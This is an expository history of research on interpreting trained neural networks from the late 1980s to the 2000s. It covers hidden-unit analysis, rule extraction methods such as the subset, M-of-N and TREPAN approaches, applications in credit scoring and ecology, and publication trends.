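# Why research on interpreting trained neural networks declined in the late 1990s and 2000s

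## What it meant to interpret a trained network in the mid-1990s

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples, so what the network has learned is stored as a long list of numbers rather than as rules written by a person. Interpreting a trained network means working out, from those numbers or from the network's behavior, how it gets from its inputs to its answers.

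Researchers began trying to interpret trained networks in the late 1980s, soon after a practical way to train networks with several layers became widely known. By 1995 they had a set of techniques, a shared vocabulary and survey articles. Interpretation then lost its prominence in machine learning and became a large field again only with the deep networks of the 2010s.

### Layers, hidden units and backpropagation

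Most networks of the period were layered. Input units at the bottom hold the description of a case, such as a patient's symptoms. Output units at the top hold the answer, such as a diagnosis, and signals travel upward only. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave the version that most later work used. Each unit *j* multiplies the output *y* of every unit below it by the weight *w* on the connection, and adds up the results:

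x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji

It then squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

A large positive total gives an output near 1, and a large negative total gives an output near 0. Each unit also has a bias, an adjustable constant that is added to the total and sets how easily the unit turns on.

The hidden units of a network lie between its input and its output. The designer chooses the inputs and the desired outputs, but training determines what each hidden unit responds to. Earlier networks called perceptrons also had units in the middle, but their designers fixed the incoming connections by hand, so those units did not learn.

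The training procedure is backpropagation. The weights start as small random numbers. In a forward pass the network computes its outputs for an example, layer by layer, and the procedure compares them with the desired outputs *d*:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Backpropagation uses the chain rule to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the network's error, starting at the output units and working back one layer at a time. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds or thousands of passes through the training examples. Because it adjusts weights only to lower the error, the procedure does not favor hidden units whose roles a person could name.

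Sometimes a trained network can still be understood completely. Rumelhart and his coauthors trained a network with six on-or-off inputs to detect whether a pattern was symmetrical about its middle. It needed only two hidden units. In each, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. Both hidden units then stayed off, and the output unit, which had a positive bias, turned on. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-patterns a different total, so only an exact mirror image could cancel it. Any other pattern turned on one hidden unit, which suppressed the output.

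Few networks are like this. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, gave several reasons. A typical network had hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. The effect of one input could depend on the values of the others, and could even reverse as they changed, so it was usually impossible to say what an input did by itself. Hidden units also tended to learn distributed representations.

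*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a distributed representation as one in which each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. A local representation has one unit per entity, which makes it much easier to know what the units stand for. Sharing units among entities makes each unit hard to label, but it has the large advantage of helping the network generalize. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weight changes also affect its answers about gorillas, because the pattern for gorillas is similar.

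### Three practices

The oldest practice was to look at the hidden units and try to work out what they responded to. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes the best-known case, a network that also appears in the backpropagation paper. It learned facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt), it had to turn on the output units for the right relatives. After training the network for 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, Hinton drew the weights from the 24 people to the first six hidden units. One unit separated English from Italian people. Another coded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level, and a third coded the branch of the family. None of this was explicit in the input, which gave each person a separate unit. The network answered all four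 held-out facts correctly in one run and three of them in another.

Reading a network this way took considerable care. None of the six units coded the person's sex, which looked odd until Hinton noticed that every relationship term already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds no information. Hinton had also shrunk every weight by 0.2 percent after each update to make the weights easier to interpret, because a weight then stayed large only if it kept reducing the error.

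In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call the backpropagation paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the present-day research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. They credit it with labeling the rule in each neuron and weight. That is fair for the symmetry network but too generous for the family-tree network, where Rumelhart and colleagues explained only three of the six units for people.

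Other researchers applied statistics to whole patterns of hidden activity. Their favorite method was hierarchical clustering, which groups inputs that produce similar patterns over the hidden units, then merges those groups until all the inputs are joined in a single tree. In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) used it on NETtalk, a network that converts English text into speech sounds. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences. Clustering its hidden patterns separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, though the input contained no such labels. Clustering works well with distributed representations because it doesn't require interpreting individual units. However, it shows only which inputs a network treats alike, not how the weights produce that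 similarity.

Findings like these were specific to the task being studied. Baron (1994) made this complaint in the survey *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* and presented the second practice, rule extraction, as a more general approach. Rule extraction means producing readable rules, trees or state machines that reproduce a trained network's behavior.

Craven and Shavlik illustrated the idea with a single output unit and five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the bias is −9, and the unit turns on if the total is above zero. If x1 and x2 are true, they contribute 10, which leaves 1 after the bias. x3 can only add to that and x4 has no effect, so only x5 could turn the unit off. This gives the rule that the unit turns on if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. Two more rules complete the description. The unit also turns on if x1, x2 and x3 are all true,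 or if x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false. Together, the three rules are equivalent to the single condition that x1 is true and at least two of x2, x3 and "not x5" are true.

An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built their extraction method around such rules and tried it on two problems from molecular biology. Searching for rules takes a lot of computation when a network has many inputs and several layers, but the aim is still to describe the network with rules.

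The third practice dealt with recurrent networks, which process sequences. Their hidden activity at one step feeds back in as extra input at the next, so it can carry a memory of what came before. Sequences that follow simple enough rules can be described by a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on strings from such a machine until it could recognize them perfectly. They then clustered the hidden patterns and found that these carried information about the whole path taken so far. By the early 1990s researchers were treating groups of similar hidden patterns as states and writing out an explicit machine. Baron's example is a network trained to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. The method was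 attractive because, when the training strings came from a known machine, researchers could check the extracted machine against it.

### What the researchers wanted

Some researchers interpreted networks in order to study the mind. They worked in connectionism, the program in cognitive science that explains thought and learning with networks of simple units. Hidden units had a significance for them that they lacked in engineering, because the internal representations of a network that behaves as people do are a hypothesis about people's own. Hinton and colleagues wrote that the best psychological evidence for distributed representations was how well their strengths and weaknesses matched those of the human mind. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, compared NETtalk with human performance and reported similarities, including that its learning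 followed a power law. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, was still studying such questions, and used four statistical methods on a single model. But both 1986 papers on the family trees included a warning that backpropagation was not a plausible account of learning in the brain, and researchers continued to dispute whether networks were theories of the mind at all.

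A second group wanted networks whose decisions could be explained to the people who used them. Towell and Shavlik argued that it is hard to trust a network with real problems if its decisions cannot be understood. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, likewise started from the criticism that people could not understand networks that otherwise worked remarkably well. The standard of comparison was the expert system, a program that reasons from explicit rules and can therefore list the ones it used. Baron describes a medical network by Stephen Gallant that partly met this standard. It could produce if-then rules for its conclusions, and doctors judged the rules reasonable, though Gallant meant the system to help the people who build expert systems, not replace them.

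Others cared more about the data than the network, and hoped that training had picked out regularities nobody had written down. Hinton compared this to the way chemists arrived at terms such as "acid", "salt" and "base", which group substances that look very different so that general laws can be stated. Craven and Shavlik wanted to bring networks into data mining, the search for insight in large collections of data. They thought networks were underused there because they were slow to train and hard to comprehend. Baron's survey includes a modest success. In a network that had learned to make the first bid in the card game bridge, one hidden unit tracked the number of points in the hand, and others counted the cards in each suit.

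A single paper often combined these aims, but they have different requirements, and this matters when judging a set of extracted rules.

### The 1995 classification

By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods to need classifying. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle did this in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), and later surveys mostly followed their scheme. They began by warning that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs, and they cited work on explanation in expert systems as well as papers on networks.

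*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists the scheme's five dimensions: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, whether it needs a special kind of network or training, the quality of the rules, and the amount of computation required. The second, which Andrews and his coauthors named translucency, became the usual way to divide the field.

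A decompositional method describes each hidden and output unit separately, much as in the five-input example, and then combines the descriptions into rules for the whole network. Towell and Shavlik's decompositional method relies on every unit being almost fully on or almost fully off, since otherwise a unit can't stand for a condition that is true or false. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method that queries the network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. Mixed methods, called "eclectic" in the original scheme, examine the units but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

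The scheme grew out of work on feedforward networks, which are layered and have no feedback. Three years later, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) observed in *Truth will come to light* that most techniques still dealt with feedforward networks.

Researchers judged the quality of the rules by four measures. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer on new cases. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network. Consistency is whether rules extracted after retraining the network make the same predictions. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules. Researchers usually measured it by counting the rules and the conditions in each, which was easier than testing whether people understood them.

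Fidelity, how often extracted rules agree with the network, is easy to confuse with accuracy, how often they are right. For example, if a network that sorts cases into two classes is right on 90 of 100 new cases, and the rules agree with it on 95, their fidelity is 95 percent. Their accuracy depends on the five disagreements. Since there are only two classes, it is 85 percent if the network was right on all five and 95 percent if it was wrong on all five. In the latter case, the rules are more accurate than the network but still misdescribe it in five cases.

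Towell and Shavlik reported that their rules were nearly as accurate as the networks they came from. Similar accuracy alone is little evidence of fidelity, which is how often the rules give the same answer as the network. A network and a set of rules can each be right on 90 cases out of 100 and still disagree on 20, if they never make a mistake on the same case. Those 20 disagreements are a serious defect for a doctor who wants to know why the network made a particular diagnosis, but they might not matter to a biologist looking for a pattern in DNA.

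## How much the research declined and where it continued

The number of papers offering new ways to extract rules from trained networks hardly changed between the early and late 1990s, but after 1995 almost none appeared at the main machine-learning conferences. The number fell by about half after 2000. By then, people in fields such as lending and ecology were doing much of the interpreting.

### Counting the papers

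The fullest count comes from El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who looked for methods of extracting rules from feedforward networks. They dated the first method to 1988 and reported many papers in the 1990s, then a decline, then a recent revival. They searched the major academic databases and seven earlier surveys, with no limit on the year, and followed up the related-work sections of the papers they found. They kept papers in English that described a method clearly and tested it, and left out those that only applied an existing method. The final set had 89 papers and 81 distinct methods.

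They plotted the papers by year but did not give yearly totals. Their tables and text cite 88 papers for particular methods, one fewer than their stated total. The figures below come from sorting those 88 by date, type and venue. NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML are the leading machine-learning conferences.

| Years | Papers presenting a method | Of these, with a decompositional method | Of these, at NIPS or ICML |
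|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1991–1995 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| 1996–2000 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| 2001–2005 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 2006–2010 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2011–2015 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016–2020 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The most papers in a single year, seven, appeared in 1993, but the average stayed the same in the late 1990s. The fewest appeared in 2011–2015, when deep networks were already attracting wide attention, so rule extraction did not revive as soon as neural networks did.

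Decompositional methods, which describe each hidden and output unit separately, declined faster than other methods. They appear in 26 of the 40 papers from 1991–2000, 8 of the 19 from 2001–2010, and 2 of the 19 from 2016–2020. Researchers who kept extracting rules became less interested in what individual units did.

These counts have large gaps. El Mekkaoui and colleagues left out recurrent networks, although *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2005) described extraction from them as an active field since the early 1990s. The researchers also left out fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true ("the temperature is high"). The counts also exclude studies that examined hidden units without producing rules, including most of the psychological work.

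The review omits some papers even within its scope, such as *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991), which appeared at NIPS, and *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, Bandar and McLean, 2007), which introduced a new method in an IEEE journal. Since there are omissions both before and after 2000, the fall from 40 papers in one decade to 19 in the next is probably real, but the difference between 9 and 10 is not meaningful. The figures also don't account for the growth of machine learning. The 19 papers from 2016–2020 match the output of the early 1990s, but they made up a far smaller share of the field.

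Publication dates also lag behind the work. Dancey and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2005, and it appeared in August 2007. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay circulated a version of their 2001 article on extraction as a technical report in 1998. If delays like these were common, researchers were starting fewer projects by the late 1990s, before the number of papers fell.

### Leaving the main conferences

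The decline at conferences came earlier and was much sharper. The list has seven papers from NIPS and ICML between 1991 and 1995, then none until an ICML paper in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI, the main conferences for artificial intelligence in general, have one paper each before 1996, then none until two AAAI papers in 2018.

The timing is odd, because 1996 was also the year the field looked best organized. NIPS hosted a workshop on rule extraction that year, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues take as a sign of the subject's standing. Andrews and Diederich, two of the three people behind the 1995 classification, edited the proceedings of another workshop at a British artificial-intelligence meeting. But a workshop is weaker evidence of standing than papers in the main program, because it shows only that enough specialists wanted to meet and doesn't establish that the wider conference was interested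 in their results.

Seven papers in five years was a small presence, and five of them came from two groups. Craven and Shavlik wrote three, and Michael Mozer coauthored two. Craven completed a doctoral thesis on rule extraction in 1996. With numbers this small, the subject could have disappeared from NIPS and ICML because a handful of people moved on to other problems. The absence of papers doesn't show that reviewers had turned against the subject, because the count doesn't include rejected submissions.

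The papers of 1996–2000 appeared mostly in journals and at smaller conferences. Three were in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, whose readers worked on databases and data mining, and several others were in journals devoted to neural networks. Krishnan presented a systematic search for decompositional rules at the NIPS workshop and published a closely related search technique with two coauthors in *Pattern Recognition Letters* in 1999. Saito and Nakano presented work on discovering numerical laws at the same workshop and published a closely related method for regression rules in *Neural Networks* in 2002. After 2000, publication moved further from machine learning, to *European Journal of Operational Research*, *Expert Systems with Applications* and *Applied Soft Computing*.

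### Did the methods keep improving?

In 2007, Dancey and his coauthors wrote that methods for extracting decision trees from neural networks, including TREPAN from 1995, produced reasonable results on many data sets. However, they found that a significant gap in accuracy remained between the networks and the trees. Fidelity was also low on many data sets, meaning that the tree and the network disagreed on a significant number of cases.

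Their own method began much as TREPAN does. It replaced the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, then generated similar cases and used the network to classify those too. It then built a decision tree from the enlarged data set. Each branch of this tree ended in a logistic regression instead of the usual single class. A logistic regression multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

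Dancey and colleagues tested the method on 12 standard data sets. Its trees had higher accuracy and fidelity than those of ExTree, an earlier extraction method, and C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees. Part of the gain in fidelity came from using logistic regressions, which have the same form as a single unit in a neural network. This put weighted sums back into the explanation, although rule extraction had set out to remove them. Dancey and colleagues still counted their trees as more comprehensible than earlier ones.

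Other work in the 2000s changed how programs searched for rules more than it changed what the rules could express. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list methods that search with simulated ant colonies, artificial immune systems and genetic programming. Most of the methods in their review suit networks with no more than three hidden layers. Surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020 still sorted such methods into the pedagogical, decompositional and eclectic classes of the 1995 scheme. This suggests that the field was adding methods faster than it was changing what they could do, though measuring the rate of progress would require running old and new methods on the same networks.

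### Credit scoring

Rule extraction suited lending because a lender may have to explain why it turned down an applicant. Baesens, Setiono and colleagues argued in *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* (2001) that extracted rules could help experts give such explanations. They proposed displaying the rules as a decision table, a grid that shows combinations of conditions and the decision for each. A credit officer can use the table to find the decision for an applicant without working through a list of rules.

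They presented this work at an information systems conference. Two years later it appeared in *Management Science*, where Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) examined three real sets of credit data in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*. El Mekkaoui and her coauthors list neither paper. They excluded applications of existing methods, so their count understates how much people used rule extraction in the 2000s.

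It is less clear that lenders adopted rule extraction. Two members of the credit-scoring team co-wrote a survey of the field, *Using rule extraction to improve the comprehensibility of predictive models* (Huysmans, Baesens and Vanthienen, 2006), which covers extraction from neural networks and support vector machines. The survey reported that both kinds of model had outperformed others in benchmark studies but were still largely restricted to research settings, and it blamed their lack of explanations. The most likely readers of the credit papers were therefore other researchers in management and information systems.

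### Ecology

Ecologists used networks as statistical models, such as for predicting where a species would be found, and wanted to know which inputs mattered. They had little use for a description of the hidden units. Most relied on a formula G. David Garson published in 1991, and by the early 2000s they were testing it against other methods.

Garson's formula starts from the paths through the network. An input *i* can affect the output through each hidden unit *j*, and the strength of that path is the weight going in multiplied by the weight coming out:

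c_ij = w_ij × v_j

The formula then ignores the signs, and works out what share of each hidden unit's total belongs to each input:

r_ij = |c_ij| / Σ_k |c_kj|

Adding an input's shares over all the hidden units, and scaling the results so that they sum to 100 percent, gives its importance. The main alternative, the connection-weight method, keeps the signs and simply adds up the paths:

importance of i = Σ_j w_ij × v_j

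Garson's formula and the connection-weight method can rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and input A has path strengths of 3 and −3, while input B has path strengths of 1 and 1. Garson's formula gives A 75 percent of the importance and B 25 percent. The connection-weight method gives A a score of zero, because its two paths cancel, and B a score of 2.

A 2003 comparison of eight methods in *Ecological Modelling* used real data, for which nobody knew the true importance of each input. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, instead simulated data with known relationships and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. The connection-weight method had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, and was the only one that consistently ranked all the inputs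 correctly. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's formula, which ecologists used most, came last.

This is a better test than most rule-extraction papers offered, because the right answer was known. The ranking may still not carry over to other kinds of relationship. The connection-weight method adds up the paths from each input, which works when inputs have separate effects that accumulate but fails when the output depends on how they combine. In the symmetry network of Rumelhart and his coauthors, for example, the two hidden units have the same weights with opposite signs, and both suppress the output equally. The paths from every input therefore cancel, and the method would give all six inputs an importance of about zero, even though changing any one of them can change the answer.

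Ecologists still saw the field as active. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, described the search for a robust way to interpret networks as "the subject of much current research". They proposed scrambling each input in turn to measure its contribution. In hydrology, *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* (2003) used rule extraction on artificial data to check whether a network had learned the right relationships. Extraction gave better information about this than the usual measure of average error. A network can have a small error without having learned the right relationships, which is a serious problem for a scientist using it to understand a river.

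### Logic and neural-symbolic research

Some neural-symbolic researchers, who combine neural networks with formal logic, kept working on rule extraction because they wanted to put existing knowledge into a network as rules, train the network on data, and then read the improved rules back out.

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, went beyond measuring how often extracted rules agreed with a network. They proved that their extraction method was sound, meaning that the network behaves as each extracted rule states. For a restricted class of networks, which they called regular, they also proved that it was complete, meaning that the rules miss nothing the network does. The method puts the possible inputs into a partial order so that it can skip parts of the search, then simplifies the rules it finds.

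To handle networks in general, they showed that every non-regular network contains regular parts. They then extracted rules from each part and combined them in a way that preserved soundness, though they did not claim that it preserved completeness. They reported very high fidelity on standard examples and real problems.

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues published their paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, a journal with many readers who worked on logic and reasoning, and it has since been cited 190 times according to Scopus. By August 2005 neural-symbolic researchers also had their own workshop, in Edinburgh. It covered topics from programs for robots to ways of encoding logic in networks, so extraction was now one topic among many.

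### Visualization

Researchers in computer graphics tried to interpret networks by drawing them. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, complained that earlier drawings showed only the weights, not the data. A large weight means little if the input it multiplies is always small, so they let the user pick one or more cases and drew the network as it responded to them. They used thick lines for strong connections and large circles for important units.

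Tzeng and Ma first applied their method to a brain scan. The network classified each small cube of the scan as brain tissue or not, using 11 inputs: the cube's brightness, how sharply the brightness changed there, the brightness of its six neighbors, and its position in three dimensions. In the drawing of a network with 20 hidden units, the cube's own brightness and the rate of change seemed to hardly matter. Tzeng and Ma checked this by comparing the errors of networks with different inputs. Leaving out either of the two made little difference, while a network given only those two did badly however long they trained it. In a related task, finding the boundaries between tissues, they removed the four hidden units that appeared least important in the drawing. This reduced the computation needed to run the network by 15 percent and changed the result by about 0.5 percent.

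Tzeng and Ma then tried a larger network, which sorted email into spam and legitimate messages. It had 82 inputs, one for each word or phrase, and 100 hidden units, and was trained on 400 messages. The drawing showed "free" and "need" as important words. It showed "http" as less important, since the term appeared in nearly all the spam but also in plenty of legitimate mail. At this size the lines were too cluttered to study, so they instead used a panel that showed only the inputs.

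Tzeng and Ma adapted Garson's formula to measure the importance of the inputs, a year after Olden and his coauthors had found it the worst of the methods they tested. Tzeng and Ma had read some of the ecologists' work, including the 2003 comparison, but did not cite the newer one by Olden's group. Research on interpretation in the 2000s was spread over several fields, each with its own journals, and researchers in one field could easily miss a result from another.

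### Two explanations for the decline

El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that the research may have declined because interest in neural networks fell. Mueller and colleagues give a different explanation in their history of the subject. They write that rule extraction remained popular throughout the 1990s and early 2000s, but that as networks grew, so did the number of rules in them, until people could no longer follow the explanations that extraction produced. They say this led to the rise of visualization in the 2000s.

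The sources disagree about dates less than they appear to. The group behind the 1995 classification wrote in a paper published in 2000 that research on extraction had "continued unabated" for almost ten years. That paper appeared in a volume from a 1998 meeting, so its claim can cover only the 1990s, and the count of papers from that decade supports it. Mueller and his coauthors have extraction staying popular a few years too long if popularity is measured by new methods, though work like the credit-scoring papers supports their dating.

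The sizes of the networks fit their explanation less well, because the networks that people tried to interpret had not grown larger than those of the 1980s. The brain-scan network of 2005 had 240 connections, at the low end of what Craven and Shavlik had called typical in the 1990s. The spam network, which Tzeng and Ma chose to demonstrate their method on something larger, had only 8,300. NETtalk, which Rosenberg was already analyzing in 1987, had more than 18,000.

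Researchers were already visualizing neural networks before rule extraction failed, so visualization did not arise as a replacement for it. Tzeng and Ma cite a survey of ways to draw networks that Craven and Shavlik published in 1992, before either was known for extracting decision trees from networks.

The growth of neural networks explains the earlier decline much less well than it explains what happened after 2012, when researchers began to share large pre-trained networks such as the image classifier AlexNet. Mueller and colleagues write that the rapid growth of these models made the old extraction methods impractical or their results hard to interpret. But few people had published new methods in the decade before 2012.

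In the earlier period, researchers may have chosen small networks because their methods could not handle larger ones. If so, the networks they studied reveal little about the ones other people were using. But it would also mean that growth in network size did not stop the research, because the methods were already struggling with networks of a few thousand connections, which were ordinary in the mid-1990s.

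## Why extracting rules from feedforward networks did not scale

In the early 1990s the standard way to extract rules from a feedforward network was to search, one unit at a time, for sets of inputs that are enough to turn the unit on. Towell and Shavlik called this the subset method. It can describe a small network exactly, but both the search and the list of rules can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Later methods avoided this growth by assuming more about the network or by ignoring its hidden units.

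### The subset method

The method treats every unit as fully on (1) or fully off (0). An input with a positive weight can then only help to turn a unit on, and an input with a negative weight can only help to turn it off. There are three steps:

1. For each hidden and output unit, find sets of positively weighted inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold, the total it needs to turn on. Try single inputs first, then pairs, then larger sets.
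2. For each set, find the negatively weighted inputs that could cancel it. Write a rule that lists the positive inputs as conditions and excludes the cancelling ones. Drop any rule that a more general rule already covers.
3. Merge the rules across layers, by replacing each hidden unit in the output unit's rules with the rules for that hidden unit.

For the earlier example of a single unit with five inputs, the first two steps give the same three rules, and working them out by hand takes a minute. But the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) compared single units with networks that have hidden layers. At a single unit, the sign of each weight determines whether a rule might need that input to be true or false, so a rule either includes the input in that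 form or leaves it out. That makes 2^n possible rules for *n* inputs, or about a million for 20 inputs. In a network with hidden layers, an input's effect can reverse, so a rule from inputs to outputs may require the input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. That makes 3^n possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

Trying the inputs in order of weight saves more work, because if the input with the largest weight can't turn the unit on alone, no other single input can. Craven cites a result by Sethi and Yoo that such a search visits on the order of √(2n/π) × 2^n/n sets. That is about 187,000 sets for 20 inputs, and the number still nearly doubles with each extra input.

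A faster search doesn't help if there are too many rules. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs with equal weights and turns on when at least 10 of them are true. No smaller set of true inputs is enough, so the unit needs a separate rule for each of the 184,756 possible sets of 10. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 10 of these 20", describes the unit completely.

Merging multiplies the rules again. If an output unit needs three hidden units to be on, and each of those has 20 rules, replacing the hidden units with their rules gives 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 combinations.

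Researchers dealt with this by capping the search. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the first extraction methods in 1988, allowed at most four conditions in a rule. According to Towell and Shavlik, the method still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. A cap can also produce rules that misdescribe the network. Craven pointed out that if a correct rule has to exclude three inputs and the search allows only two exclusions, Saito and Nakano's test could accept a rule that is too general.

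Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead of their length. On a DNA task described below, their version of the subset method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions that were clearly less accurate than the network. They admitted to using the subset method as a "straw man" to compare with their own method, so a more careful version might have done better, though it would still have faced the same exponential growth.

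### Grouping the weights

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the subset method's long lists often contained simple patterns, such as every way of choosing three conditions from four. Their M-of-N method looks for those patterns directly. For each unit, it groups inputs that have similar weights and gives every input in a group the group's average weight. It then deletes groups that make no difference to whether the unit turns on. These changes disturb the network, so the method retrains the biases while holding the weights fixed, then writes a rule for each unit.

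For example, suppose a unit has three inputs with weights near 6.1, four with weights near 1.1, and a threshold of 11. One large input and all four small ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large inputs add up to 12.2, which is above it. The small inputs therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 large inputs". The method counts the members of a group, so it doesn't have to list their combinations. Towell and Shavlik estimated that its running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of connections to a unit.

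Towell and Shavlik's method for extracting rules only works if a network's weights fall into groups, and they built their networks so that the weights would. Their program, KBANN, turns a set of human-written rules into a network. Each intermediate conclusion in the rules becomes a hidden unit named after it, and each condition becomes a connection with a large weight. The program also adds weak connections so that training can bring in conditions the rules left out. Before training, the weights are therefore either large or close to zero. Towell and Shavlik found that the hidden units' names usually still fitted after training, so they could use them to label the extracted rules. They acknowledged that their method needed networks that were comprehensible from the start.

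They tested it on two tasks from molecular biology. The first was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The examples were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 DNA letters long and coded by 228 input units. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, recognized none of the promoters because they required perfect matches, which real promoters rarely have. The second task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA. For this they used 1,000 examples and 21 textbook rules, which were right 61 percent of the time.

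On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method Towell and Shavlik compared, including the decision-tree program C4.5. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the network's. Nine rules replaced a network of about 3,000 connections, but Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky" because several were weighted sums of conditions instead of simple counts. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules again matched the network, but so did C4.5, which learns from the data without a network. Extracting rules from a trained network therefore improved accuracy over C4.5 on only one of the two tasks.

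The extracted rules agreed with the network on 99 percent of the training examples for promoters and 93 percent for splice junctions. On the examples that the network got wrong, however, they agreed with it only 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik thought that extraction corrected some of the network's mistakes by removing weak connections that had fitted accidental features of the training data. This is useful to a biologist who wants better rules, but the rules are little help in explaining the network's mistakes, most of which they don't reproduce.

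By 1995 researchers had a much faster way to find an M-of-N rule for a single unit. Alexander and Mozer (1995), in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, calculated that a unit with *k* inputs has 2k × 3^(k−1) possible M-of-N rules, which is more than 46 billion for 20 inputs. They then showed that if the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, the best rule with a given number of conditions always uses the inputs with the largest weights, so a unit with 20 inputs has at most 110 candidates to check. Their method calculates the ideal weights for each candidate and picks the one whose ideal weights are closest to the unit's actual weights.

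Alexander and Mozer's results were much easier to read than Towell and Shavlik's. In one artificial test, the correct answer was "exactly two of these six conditions", which takes 15 rules of six conditions each without M-of-N rules. Their method expressed it as "at least two, but not three", and was right on all 432 cases. For promoters, its single rule was that a sequence is a promoter if it matches at least 5 of 13 listed DNA letters. But this rule was right on only 87.6 percent of new cases, compared with 94.2 percent for the network it came from. The main problem at a single unit was now whether a short rule could describe the unit at all, rather than how to search for one.

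### Why distributed representations defeat unit-by-unit rules

Decompositional methods, which extract rules from one unit at a time, require each unit to be nearly on or nearly off. Each unit must also mean something by itself, or a rule about it will explain nothing. Distributed representations, which spread each concept over many units, can violate both requirements.

Suppose an output unit turns on when the activations of three hidden units add up to more than 1. If each is at 0.4, the total is 1.2 and the output turns on. A method that rounds each hidden unit to on or off will treat all three as off, so its rules will wrongly predict that the output stays off. In Hinton's family-tree network, rounding would have erased the intermediate value that marked the middle generation.

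Towell and Shavlik did not consider this assumption very restrictive, because a designer can make the squashing function steeper so that units end up near 0 or 1. Craven replied that hidden units in trained networks often take graded values, and that even output units are not always near 0 or 1. In tasks with many classes, the network's answer is usually the class with the most active output unit, whether or not that unit is close to 1.

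Making the units behave like switches doesn't give them meanings. Craven cited evidence that networks often use a large set of hidden units to represent a smaller set of features. In such a network, the rule for each unit describes only part of a feature, and the reader has to work out which parts belong together. A decompositional method will also produce about four times as many sets of rules for a network with 40 hidden units as for one with 10, even if the two compute much the same function.

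One response was to train networks to be easier to describe. Craven and Shavlik's 1993 paper *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* used soft weight-sharing, a training method that pulls weights into groups as the network learns. This made it possible to use M-of-N extraction on networks that had not been built from existing rules. Other researchers pushed weights toward a few fixed values, or removed as many connections as they could before extracting rules.

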